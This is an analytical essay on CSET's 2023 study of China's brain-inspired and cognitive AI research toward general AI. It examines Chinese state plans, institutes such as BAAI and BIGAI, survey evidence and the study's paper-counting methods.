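# "China's Cognitive AI Research": CSET's 2023 study of China's brain-inspired work toward general AI

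## The claim under test and the evidence of China's state plans

General AI is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. For most of the field's history, AI systems were narrow. For example, a program that recognised faces could not also translate a sentence. Some researchers have looked for a way past that limit by studying the human mind, since people can reason, plan and apply skills from one task to another. China's planners took an interest early. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, found brain science and cognition among the top research priorities of a 2006 national science plan, nine years before any Chinese ministry notice mentioned AI.

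In July 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, published *China's Cognitive AI Research*. Its four authors were William Hannas, the Central Intelligence Agency's former senior expert for open-source analysis of China; Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist in Chinese science and technology; the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber; and the data scientist Daniel Chou. They examined whether China's research supports the public claim by Chinese scientists and officials that the country is working toward general AI. They concluded from 850 scientific papers that the claim is genuine.

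CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* describes the move toward broadly capable AI as "a matter of state policy". Research papers can show what scientists work on but not that the state asked for it, so this claim depends on what Chinese officials have written.

### General AI, cognitive AI and brain-inspired AI

The Chinese term is 通用人工智能, in which 通用 means "general" or "common" and the rest means "artificial intelligence". English writers translate it as either "general AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected "AGI" because most definitions of it take human beings as the standard. Human intelligence comes with emotion, consciousness and morality, but a machine could solve many kinds of problems without any of them. An analyst who looks only for humanlike machines may therefore miss other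 capable ones. They argued that the Chinese word order avoids this problem because "general" describes artificial intelligence, not intelligence as such. In the hundreds of Chinese documents they examined, the term was consistent with a search for more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above the human level.

The 2023 study uses "AGI" in its opening sentence as another name for broadly capable AI, without explaining the choice. The most likely reason is convenience, since in 2022 Hannas and colleagues had already allowed themselves to use the word, in their own stripped-down sense, where they could not avoid it. A reader who takes "AGI" to mean a machine equal to a person will still read more into the 2023 conclusion than the evidence was meant to support. The human standard had also returned. The 2023 search for relevant papers included artificial emotion, self-consciousness and moral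 reasoning, and *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a later CSET report, defines general AI in terms of matching or exceeding most human cognitive skills.

The 2023 study's first endnote draws a second distinction, between brain-inspired AI and cognitive AI. Brain-inspired AI uses neuroscience to improve AI systems. Cognitive AI aims directly at reproducing human mental abilities, with or without neuroscience. The study classes large language models as cognitive AI. These are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further.

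Two Chinese systems show why the distinction between brain-inspired and cognitive AI matters. Shi Luping's group at Tsinghua University created Tianjic, a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate the structure of the brain. It is brain-inspired AI in the plain sense. In 2021 the search company Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory launched ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model with 260 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues classed Baidu's work as "mainstream" computing, separate from that of the brain-inspired laboratories. Under the 2023 endnote, however, ERNIE 3.0 Titan is cognitive AI, as are OpenAI's GPT-3 and every other large language model. Evidence that China pursues cognitive AI therefore does little to distinguish it from the United States. Large-scale work on brain-inspired AI would point to something particular about China's approach, and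 that finding needs its own evidence.

### The plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. "China's Cognitive AI Research" interprets the plan as calling general AI a key to world dominance in AI and to a first-mover advantage, the lasting lead from getting there early, and as endorsing brain-inspired AI as a path toward general AI.

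DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives a more mixed picture. Under the plan, China was to be in step with the world's advanced level by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Most of the text is about uses of AI in factories, farms, hospitals, courts, traffic and defence. The phrase "first-mover advantage" appears in the opening paragraph and again among the basic principles, both times referring to AI as a whole.

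General AI is much harder to find. The Chinese text of the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) contains the string 通用人工智能 only once, at the end of the first item in a box of research topics. Grammatically, the topic could be either mathematical models of general AI or general mathematical models for AI. DigiChina's translators chose the second reading, writing "common AI data models". The box gives this reading some support, because three items further down 通用 describes computing methods for swarm intelligence, where it can only mean "common" or "general-purpose". Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, takes the first reading in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) and treats the phrase as proof that general AI was a research target from the start. But he also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped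 short" of using the term.

The plan better supports what CSET says about brain-inspired research. The Chinese word for "brain-inspired", 类脑, occurs twenty times in it. Brain-inspired intelligence is among the fields in which the State Council wanted major breakthroughs by 2030, and brain-inspired computing is one of eight areas of basic theory, with its own programme of work on perception, learning and memory. The drafters grouped it with advanced machine learning and quantum computing as research that might change the whole paradigm of AI, but they did not write that it leads to general AI.

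Some passages come close to describing general AI without naming it. The drafters wanted machine learning with "strong generalization capabilities", and hybrid systems, which join people and machines, whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Someone who already believes that general AI is the goal can fairly point to these as its components. But CSET itself drew the link from these components to the goal, and from the goal to the first-mover advantage. Hannas and Chang acknowledged this in 2021, when they wrote that "to us" the phrase suggested a country using an early lead in AI to pull beyond the reach of its rivals. A year later, Hannas and colleagues explained that AI may come to produce better versions of itself, so that the gap keeps widening. The plan does not describe such a loop. The State Council's own reasons for wanting a lead are industrial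 growth, national security and a stronger base of original research.

Funding followed the plans' language about the brain. Hannas and Chang report that in January 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds individual scholars, made AI a grant category of its own and gave "cognitive and neuroscience-inspired AI" nine subcategories, from models of attention and memory to brain-like chips. A draft call for proposals under the plan's main research programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议* (2020), opens with neural networks modelled on the structure and function of the brain, followed by spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in timed pulses as biological neurons do. Applicants for the first topic had to build a model with at least about a million artificial neurons and cut the labelled data it needed to about a tenth. The drafters justified this topic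 on the grounds that existing networks need too many labelled examples, adapt badly, waste energy and are hard to interpret. These are good reasons to study the brain even if one isn't pursuing general AI.

### The Politburo statement and Beijing's measures

Fynn Heide gave a different history in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (June 2023), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Heide found that the 2017 plan and later documents "rarely mention general systems", and dated the change to a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, on 28 April 2023. It was the first Politburo meeting whose official account promoted general AI.

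Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the state news agency's English account, reports in one sentence that China must attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence, foster innovation and stay alert to risks. The sentence closes a paragraph on modernising industry, straight after electric-car chargers and power grids. *China's Cognitive AI Research* cites it in an endnote as an instruction from Xi Jinping to his Politburo, and contrasts it with Western experts' calls at the time for a pause in AI research. Xinhua attributes the sentence to the meeting, which Xi chaired, not to Xi himself.

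The April 2023 statement cannot have prompted the research in the 2023 study, because nearly all of the study's papers appeared between 2018 and 2022, a period the authors chose in order to catch work done after the 2017 plan. If state policy directed that research toward general AI, the direction came from the 2017 plan, which barely mentions general AI, or from below the national level. Lower-level support did exist. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry, and in November 2021 the city announced an innovation park for general AI. Heide's date marks when the top leadership took up the term, but Chinese officials had by then been funding work under that name for more than two years.

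It is less clear what the leadership meant by the term. ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier, and South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* placed the Politburo's sentence in the context of ChatGPT's success. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy, defined the term, in Heide's translation, as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A good language model could meet much of that definition.

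Beijing's city government turned the sentence into policy within weeks. In the official English text of its May 2023 measures, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) aimed to promote the growth of the city's "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector", treating general AI as an existing industry. The first heading is computing power, under which developers of large models were to get subsidised access to chips, which American export controls had made scarce. Better training data and research on algorithms came next. In both Heide's and Johnson's accounts, the "new paths" to general AI come last among the research tasks. Johnson identifies these paths as brain-inspired systems and embodied systems, which learn and act through a body such as a robot's. Heide concluded that China was shifting toward the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind. That is close to the opposite of pursuing a distinctive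 brain-inspired route, although the city kept the other routes open.

Draft measures of February 2025 for Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district of Beijing, would provide up to 300 million yuan a year for "new paths" and up to another 300 million for computing-power subsidies (Beijing Municipal Government, *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*). Brain-inspired AI would share the "new paths" money with new designs for large models. The city's plan for embodied AI in 2025–2027, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, opens by calling the field an important technical route to general AI. Its targets for 2027 include at least 50 core companies, at least 50 mass-produced products and more than 10,000 units made.

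The plans that followed the city's 2023 measures show the same drift toward industry. Wang (2026) reported in *China City News* that Beijing's city government issued an "AI+" plan in July 2024, partly to carry out those measures. It called for three to five advanced foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, 100 models for particular industries, and 1,000 successful applications. The main stated goal of a further plan, from January 2026, is a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan within two years.

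### General AI in Party strategy

Johnson argues that this emphasis on industry does not count against general AI, because the Party has two aims that support each other. Spreading AI through the economy brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs at the frontier free China from foreign technology and open the way to general AI. In Johnson's view, commentators who call Chinese policy pragmatic, or "application-first", overlook the second aim.

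Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who wrote *AI Superpowers*, is one of the best-known people to argue, in Hannas and Chang's summary, that China's forte is making practical AI products and not revolutionising the field. Tan Tieniu, a deputy director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, likewise said that most Chinese innovation in AI was in applications. Both were describing what China is good at, but a government may well want work that its scientists do not yet do best. Hannas and Chang thought it true but unimportant that China innovates mainly in applications, because it can learn theory from abroad.

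The Politburo's own words are better evidence of its priorities. In April 2025 it held its first study session on AI since 2018, and Johnson counts Xi's speech there as "a tacit endorsement" of general AI. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) does not contain the term. Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory and for Chinese chips and software, which fits the part of Johnson's argument about frontier AI. But Xi also told the country to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and Xinhua put those words in the headline.

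Johnson's treatment of the national policy that followed has the same weakness. In August 2025 the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which promotes the adoption of AI in virtually every industry and part of society up to 2035, along with research on various paths in AI. Johnson writes that it made general AI a national goal, but the passages quoted in support concern AI agents, scientific models and "AI-native" companies, and none mentions general AI. An industry ministry meeting in June 2025 called for both "general large models" and models for specific industries, which Johnson also takes as a sign that general AI had entered industrial strategy. The plainer reading of "general large model" is a model that serves many customers rather than one built for, say, steelmaking.

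If every policy for spreading AI is also a policy for general AI, it is hard to see what document could count against Johnson's thesis. The case for it is stronger where officials use the term "general AI" themselves, which they do mostly in the provinces and cities. Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI from 2023. Shanghai issued a notice in April 2025 that divides general AI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. These governments plainly want something they call general AI, and Shanghai treats brain-inspired intelligence as one of five kinds.

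## What scientists and institutes say: the 2022 monitoring report

A government plan for general AI does not show that any laboratory is working on it. *China's Advanced AI Research*, published in July 2022, examined who in China was taking what steps toward general AI, judging by public statements and "other common measures". Hannas and colleagues, who included three of the 2023 study's four authors, meant the resulting list of people and institutes as a foundation for later work, including that study, which was then in preparation.

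### Three routes and thirty entries

Hannas and colleagues sorted Chinese research into three routes. The first, mainstream machine learning, relies on large amounts of data and computing power. The second, brain-inspired AI, here includes mapping the brain's connections. They included the third, brain-computer interfaces, which link brain signals directly to a computer, because a person joined to a machine might achieve more than either alone. They say that most Chinese AI scientists accept this division and that state documents have used it since 2016.

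Each route has ten entries. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei lead the mainstream list. Neuroscience institutes in Beijing and Shanghai fill most of the brain-inspired list. The brain-computer interface list includes university laboratories, a start-up, a hospital centre and the makers of neuromorphic chips such as Tianjic. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) appears under both mainstream machine learning and brain-computer interfaces, but not on the brain-inspired list, although it runs a research centre for brain-inspired intelligence.

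The authors chose the entries by professional status, accomplishments, published research and declarations of intent, of which there were many. Tencent's developers called their game-playing program Juewu "a seed" of general AI. Alibaba wanted to bring its M6 model, with 10 trillion parameters, to "a level close to human beings". Huawei assumed in its five-year investment plan that general AI would arrive by 2030. Because such statements helped an organisation onto the list, the list is not independent evidence that Chinese laboratories intend to build general AI.

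Other entries contain no such statement. Each list appears under the heading "major Chinese entities pursuing general AI", but the centre at Shanghai's Ruijin Hospital aimed to treat depression with brain implants, and the State Key Laboratory of Brain and Cognitive Science studied learning and decision-making, partly in fruit flies. Their results may one day help someone build general AI, but that is a much weaker claim than the one in the heading.

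### The watchboard

The thirty entries were also the starting point for a "watchboard", a system that uses public sources to track signs of Chinese progress toward general AI. Hannas and colleagues wanted it to prevent both surprise and panic. They recalled the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist, and argued that good data would make a needless AI arms race less likely.

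The system begins with a database of organisations and people. The authors started with the thirty entries and added speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at China's brain-inspired institutes, and researchers found through keyword searches of Chinese journals. They then listed general warning signs, such as bigger budgets, new concentrations of computing power, the arrival of foreign specialists, or a prominent researcher's disappearance from view. They also listed research topics, including whole-brain emulation and artificial environments in which machines can learn. They derived keywords in English and Chinese from both lists. Software would periodically search for these keywords in the database, CSET's collection of scholarly literature, and news and web pages, and send any matches to analysts as alerts.

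An alert would show that someone was doing relevant work, but not how close they were to general AI. The authors knew this and did not try to build a scale for measuring progress, because nobody agrees on what general AI would be and there are no precedents.

The keyword list, which they called a first attempt, also had faults that would affect its use. "Architecture search", a method of designing neural networks automatically, appears in Chinese as 建筑搜索, a search for buildings. "Relative strength index (RSI)" is a tool for stock traders. It probably got in because AI researchers use the same initials for recursive self-improvement.

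Hannas and colleagues described two trial cases, one of which they considered a success. From 2008 to 2011, Xiamen University housed an "artificial brain" project under the AGI pioneer Hugo de Garis. Seth Baum dropped it from his worldwide survey of AGI projects in 2017, but searches in 2021 turned up a reinvigorated Institute of Artificial Intelligence at the university. Ji Rongrong, a professor there, had called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, the problem to solve on the way to general AI. The university's researchers had also written 93 papers with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with CASIA and 11 with Alibaba.

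The searches did not find a "hot" research programme, but the authors called this "likely a distinction without a difference". The difference is real because the joint papers show only that the organisations collaborate, as the authors admitted, and a university can write papers with Tencent without trying to build general AI. The Xiamen scientists' own statements about their aims are better evidence.

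The monitoring failed in Wuhan, where the authors missed early signs of major AI work. In 2020 they compiled grants from the National Natural Science Foundation for work on AI and the brain, which averaged a little under $120,000. Two grants to scientists at Wuhan's Huazhong University of Science and Technology were for $10.2 million and $2.8 million, and the authors left them out of the totals as outliers. In mid-2021 they ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers in Chinese journals, and were surprised to find Wuhan University's School of Information Management in second place for 2020, with 1,249 papers. In May 2021 a large AI computing centre opened in the city, and CASIA, Huawei and a local technology zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". The authors missed the opening and took notice in July, when CASIA announced Zidong Taichu, a model for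 images, text and sound that ran on the centre's computers.

Some of these clues look stronger in hindsight than they were. The School of Information Management had ranked first in 2015, so its second place in 2020 didn't indicate a new effort, and the two large grants paid for brain imaging. The platform was the important clue. Its name contains 通用人工智能, a term on the authors' keyword list, so a working alert system would probably have caught it.

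Hannas and colleagues asked for a team of eleven to run the watchboard properly, including six linguists, because most of the useful material is in Chinese. They say China has used open sources to monitor foreign science and technology since 1958 and employs about 100,000 people to do it.

### BAAI and BIGAI

Two state-backed institutes in Beijing show how well the three routes fit actual laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) comes first on the brain-inspired list. It opened in 2018 to bring together neuroscience, cognitive science and information science, under Huang Tiejun, a Peking University computer scientist who openly favours building superintelligence. It has since released simulation platforms and an open-source platform for "bio-intelligence". But its best-known product in 2022 was Wudao 2.0, a very large model for text and images that Hannas and colleagues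 compared to GPT-3. That product would put BAAI in the same group as Baidu and Alibaba.

BAAI has moved further in that direction. Huang now chairs its board, and Wang Zhongyuan is its president, according to Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026). At BAAI's annual conference in June 2026, Wang reported progress under headings that don't mention the brain: base models, embodied agents, and the hardware and software beneath them (HyperAI Super Neural, *From Wudao to Wujie*, 2026).

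BIGAI is on the mainstream list, which Hannas and colleagues introduced as covering compute-intensive "big data" approaches. Its director, Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020, rejects those approaches. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, which condenses a May 2023 study, reports that Zhu considers large language models misguided in method and too expensive. In the study's executive summary, CSET describes BIGAI's alternative as "small data, big task" research on brain cognition and neuroscience.

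Zhu wants a system that learns from few examples and can do many jobs, unlike a face-recognition program, which may need millions of labelled photographs to learn one. The institute's demonstration is Tongtong, a simulated child, whose development Zhu recounts in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Tongtong started in a small room with toys on a table, and learned to pick them up, move them and pile them into shapes. The developers then added space to walk around in, an apartment with a washing machine and a simulated family, and later a town. One task in the town was to work out who was responsible for a cat, which meant going back and forth between different people. What an agent learns about objects and people in one setting is meant to carry over to the next, so that each new task needs little new data.

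In *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with Yuan (2025), Zhu set three requirements for general AI. It must be able to take on an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on values instead of being driven passively by data. For example, an agent might wipe up a spilled drink unasked because it cared about a clean floor. Zhu's "Tong Test" for such abilities draws on tests psychologists use to track infant development.

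BIGAI is therefore a plain case of cognitive AI in the 2023 study's sense. Whether it is also brain-inspired is less certain, because infant development has more to do with psychology than with neurons. In the 2022 report's discussion of theory, Hannas and colleagues quote the AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who separate attempts to model biological brains from approaches "inspired by the human mind much more than the brain". The second category fits BIGAI better than any of the report's three routes, but Hannas and colleagues did not use that distinction when they sorted the Chinese institutes.

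Counting the entries to see how much of China's effort goes into brain-inspired AI would therefore be misleading, because Wudao 2.0 would fall under the brain-inspired route and Tongtong under big data. Other laboratories were changing direction when the list came out. Pengcheng Laboratory is listed as mainstream, but its director, Gao Wen, had begun to doubt that traditional methods would lead to general AI and was turning to brain-inspired ones. The list applies the three routes to whole institutes, but they work better as labels for projects.

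Zhu's programme has changed much less than BAAI's. IT之家's *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Zhu still led BIGAI, was dean of Peking University's School of Intelligence, and headed a general AI class that Peking and Tsinghua universities run together. Dong Le, a deputy director in 2021, had become executive vice-president by March 2026, when Dong Senhe (2026) interviewed her for China Daily in *Expert*. In July Zhu returned to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, the industry's main showcase in China, after largely staying away since 2019. In the headline of 晓静's (2026) interview, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, Zhu warns Chinese companies not to let "faith in Musk" lead them astray.

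### What Chinese researchers expect

The 2022 report quotes eleven Chinese scientists on the future of AI. Xu Bo, CASIA's director, called general AI a long-standing dream of the technology world. Zeng Yi, a prominent advocate of AI safety, thought some general ability might make systems more robust in unexpected situations. Ming Dong and Pan Gang spoke about joining people to machines and did not mention general AI. None of the eleven was a sceptic, but the project happened to collect these statements, so they cannot show how common such views are.

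Hannas and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which Katja Grace and others asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences how long machines would take to reach human level. The median answer was 28 years among researchers from China and 76 among those from the United States.

The evidence on brain-inspired AI in particular comes from CSET's own survey. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reported that 74 percent of the Chinese researchers who took part thought brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI. CSET had contacted 390 specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 people who worked more generally on AI or neuroscience. Only 49 of these 842 people completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 5.8 percent. CSET sent it out in January 2020, and the reminders arrived during the Spring Festival and the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak.

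The 74 percent is therefore about 36 of the 49 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could lie anywhere between roughly 60 and 85 percent. The sample was not random, and researchers with a strong interest in the subject may well have been more likely to answer. Specialists agreed more often than the others (83 percent versus 64 percent), but with groups of 24 and 25, that gap is four people.

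The survey defined AGI as "human-equivalent intelligence or better", a human standard that the 2022 report later rejected, and set no deadline. Of those who expected AGI at all, 63 percent thought it was more than ten years away. The result is reasonable evidence that some Chinese researchers believed in the brain-inspired route in 2020, but poor evidence of how widespread that belief was. The main text of the 2022 report repeats the 74 percent figure without giving the number of respondents.

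Researchers also have a financial reason to speak well of the field. The National Natural Science Foundation, which had set money aside for brain-inspired work, funded 92 percent of the specialists in the survey. Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist who appraised the field for the 2020 report, found a core of scientists in Beijing and Shanghai who were genuinely interested in brain-inspired AI. But the more provincial institutes, Wang wrote, "were happy to take the extra funding in 2016" and carried on with their existing research. Zhu similarly complains that most companies use the term "AGI" to raise money and attract attention. Zhu has also had to win support, and compared BIGAI's work, when addressing state bodies, to the "two bombs, one satellite" programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

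CSET found that BIGAI had premises for 1,000 staff and had recruited some 30 leading scientists who had studied at American and British universities. People rarely do this much for a goal they only claim to have, so the institute's intention to build general AI is hard to doubt.

Intentions and expectations are a poor guide to progress, however. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues saw no sign in their material that a breakthrough to AGI was near. About 84 percent of their respondents expected brain-inspired AI to have more impact over the next five years than any competing approach. Large language models dominated those five years, which ended in early 2025.

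## What the published papers show

For the 2023 study, CSET looked for evidence of research relevant to general AI in papers that China-affiliated scientists published in Chinese or English from 2018 to 2022, because a laboratory can say it is pursuing general AI without doing any such research. CSET did not try to measure how close China was to general AI, or whether it was ahead of anyone.

### How CSET chose the papers

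"China's Cognitive AI Research" starts with known "bottlenecks" in AI, most of them abilities that come easily to people but not to machines, and sorts them into twelve categories.

| Category | Examples of topics |
|---|---|
| Affective computing | Artificial emotion; reading feelings from faces or text |
| Applications with a human in the loop | Brain-computer interfaces, augmented cognition |
| Awareness | Self-consciousness, empathy, moral reasoning |
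| Brain-inspired AI | Brain-inspired work that goes beyond perception |
| Embodiment | Navigation, robots that learn from their surroundings |
| Generative | Large language models, image generators |
| Hardware | Neuromorphic chips, artificial neurons |
| Memory | Recall of events and associations |
| Pattern recognition learning | Learning from few examples, transferring skills |
| Perception | Vision, attention, situational awareness |
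| Reinforcement learning and imagination | Planning, creativity, games |
| Sensemaking | Common sense, causation, reasoning |

The researchers wrote search terms for each category in both languages and used them to search the internet and several databases of scholarly literature, including China's CNKI. The first searches produced about 500 papers. Many described ordinary machine learning aimed at some cognitive ability, with no neuroscience in it. The researchers kept these, citing Deng Xiaoping's remark that the colour of a cat doesn't matter as long as it catches mice. They removed pure neuroscience and left most work on brain-computer interfaces to a separate study. That field had 4,078 Chinese-authored papers, only a few of which dealt specifically with general AI.

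Keyword searches miss relevant work, so CSET also looked up other papers by the scientists who wrote the best papers it found. A paper needed three points to count as one of the best. It got two points if a subject expert approved it, one for national-level funding, and one each for being in the top half by journal ranking, by citations and by downloads.

Suppose the expert approved a paper on memory that had a national grant but appeared in a minor journal and attracted few readers. It would score three, enough for CSET to search for other work by its writers. Without the expert's approval, it would score one. An approved paper could fail only by missing all four of the other criteria, so the expert's opinion nearly decided whether a paper qualified. About a third of the papers did. Searching for other work by their writers added about 130 papers, and after removals the total was 506.

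Further searches and several rounds of pruning brought the corpus to 850 papers. The searches drew on scientists CSET had named in earlier research, studies featured on the websites of Chinese AI institutes, state grant codes, and papers from two leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022. The English-language papers were the hardest to work with because authors' names can be ambiguous. Zhu Songchun's name is unambiguous in Chinese characters, but an English-language journal may print it as "Zhu, S.", which could be many people. CSET could not match 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications to a name in Chinese characters.

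### Research in every category

The corpus contains papers in all twelve categories, and CSET concluded that Chinese scientists are researching every area thought to support general AI. Because 105 papers belong to more than one category, the 850 papers yield 995 entries. A further category holds 61 papers that discuss general AI broadly rather than a specific technical problem.

The twelve categories are so broad that any country with a large AI research community would probably have papers in all of them. Perception includes much of computer vision, and the generative category includes large language models. Scientists with no interest in general AI may also study learning from few examples because labelled medical scans are expensive. The 61 papers are more direct evidence that Chinese scholars care about general AI. CSET also cites the quality of the work, judging that the papers had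 real exploratory depth and noting that Chinese scientists publish in the leading international venues. Outsiders can inspect the corpus but, as CSET acknowledges, cannot reproduce the expert judgements that went into it.

CSET presented the result as consistent with a smaller sample from 2020. For that sample, Hannas and colleagues found 561 Chinese-language papers on brain-inspired AI from 2010 to 2019 and extracted 2,191 keywords. Where they could, they assigned each keyword by hand to one of ten categories, such as planning or episodic memory. After they removed papers with only generic keywords, the remaining 352 also covered all ten categories.

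The increase from 352 papers to 850 does not measure growth, because the second search covered papers in English as well as Chinese and used a looser definition of brain-inspired research. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues focused mainly on what they called "strong" brain-inspired AI, in which programmers write accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes and run them on computers. The 2023 corpus also includes what they called "weak" brain-inspired AI, in which a program reproduces a human skill and the brain serves only as a metaphor.

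The 2020 data show change over time better. Hannas and colleagues counted 8 papers on brain-inspired AI in 2010, 58 in 2015, 102 in 2016, 80 in 2017 and 112 in 2019. The largest jump came before the State Council issued its AI plan in July 2017. Hannas and colleagues link the jump to a national effort, begun in 2016, to merge AI with neuroscience, so the state may well have contributed to it. The 2023 corpus starts in 2018, so it provides no baseline for testing the effect of the 2017 plan.

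### Authors, institutions and foreign partners

The 850 papers have more than 2,000 authors, which CSET took as a sign of widespread interest in general AI. It recorded 1,760 of their names, usually three per paper. Only 245 of these people appear on two or more papers, and the other 86 percent appear on just one. The corpus therefore contains no evidence that most of them were pursuing a sustained programme.

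Ten scientists each have seven or more papers in the corpus. Five of them work at CASIA, including its director, Xu Bo, and Zeng Yi. Gao Wen of Pengcheng Laboratory and Huang Tiejun of BAAI are also among the ten. The corpus may cover only a small part of these scientists' work. Gao, for example, has published more than 1,000 papers. All ten had also appeared in CSET's earlier research. CSET considered this significant, but it had used leading scientists from that research as a starting point for its searches, so it was likely to find them again.

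CSET's third finding was that the research is concentrated in Beijing. Peking University has 153 papers, CASIA 152, Tsinghua University 139, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences 104 and BIGAI 39. CSET added these counts to get 587 and reported that the five institutions account for 70 percent of the corpus.

That percentage would be right only if no paper involved two of the five institutions. Many probably did. Xu Bo, for example, holds posts at both CASIA and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and BIGAI works closely with Peking and Tsinghua. CSET recorded up to two affiliations per author, and the 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which makes about 1,440 credits for 850 papers. Adding up the counts for just the twelve most prolific institutions gives 883 papers, more than the corpus contains. If every paper from the University of the Chinese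 Academy of Sciences also listed CASIA, and every BIGAI paper also listed Peking University, the five Beijing institutions would have at most 444 papers, or 52 percent.

Some of the sources also favoured particular institutions. CSET searched an English-language journal that CASIA publishes, under both its old and new names, and a former journal of Zhejiang University, which came fifth in the count with 61 papers. CSET doesn't break down the results by journal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

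Beijing's lead is still plausible. It has several of the country's strongest universities, and in October 2022 BIGAI began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI. CSET did not rule out breakthroughs elsewhere. It suggested that Beijing may be a research hub for systems that other cities, especially Wuhan, test and deploy. In late 2022 Peking University and the city government set up a joint AI institute in Wuhan, with Zhu as chief scientist.

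The fourth finding was that foreign institutions contribute to the research but do not lead it. Authors cited American affiliations on 66 papers, British ones on 18, and Australian and Singaporean ones on 11 each. All ten foreign locations together account for at most 122 papers, about 14 percent, and fewer if any paper involved more than one foreign country. Authors listed the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) as an affiliation 28 times, far more than any other foreign institution. Each author on a paper is counted separately, so these listings may come from fewer than 28 papers. CSET attributes UCLA's high count to Zhu, who ran a research centre there for 18 years.

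An affiliation shows where someone worked when a paper appeared, not where they trained or whose ideas they used. In the small 2020 survey, Hannas and colleagues found that 86 percent of respondents had studied or worked abroad and 88 percent considered foreign collaboration important to their research. The 2023 figures support the claim that most of the work takes place in Chinese institutions, but not that it could have developed without foreign science.

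### The check on the 2022 list

CSET also used the 2023 corpus to test its earlier list of institutes. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues had relied partly on public statements to identify twenty institutes pursuing general AI through mainstream or brain-inspired research. The corpus contained papers from 17 of them. These 17 averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions, and CSET concluded that its earlier choices had been valid.

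CASIA supplies more than a third of the total, but the average is still high without it, at about 17 papers for each of the other 16 institutes. However, the test was not independent of the list. CSET had searched for work by scientists it already knew and for studies on the websites of AI institutes, and both steps would tend to bring up papers from institutes on the list. A cleaner test would have searched by topic keywords alone, then checked where the authors worked. CSET's first round of searches came close to this, but the study gives institutional totals only for the final corpus.

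A large institute that publishes heavily in every branch of AI will have many papers in the twelve categories, whatever its aims. The share of each institute's AI papers that met CSET's criteria would therefore have been more informative than the raw number.

The three absent institutes are the State Key Laboratory of Brain and Cognitive Science, the Shanghai Center for Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Intelligence, and Horizon Robotics, a fairly small company that makes chips for smart vehicles. CSET explained that it had excluded papers in which AI played only a supporting role. That rule is sensible, but it adds to the doubt about whether such neuroscience centres belonged on the 2022 list.

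### Priorities and state direction

The papers selected for "China's Cognitive AI Research" are a poor guide to what matters most in Chinese AI, because the study left out most Chinese AI research. It excluded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and teaching. It also excluded an unusually large number on recognising faces, emotions and ways of walking, and on military applications, where the technology was old.

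CSET says the corpus does not represent Chinese AI research in general. CSET also did not collect papers from the United States or any other country for comparison. It says it would be useful to measure China's investment in different approaches and compare it with efforts elsewhere, but that this was not its goal. The corpus therefore cannot show that China puts a larger share of its effort into cognitive AI than other countries do, or that China is ahead.

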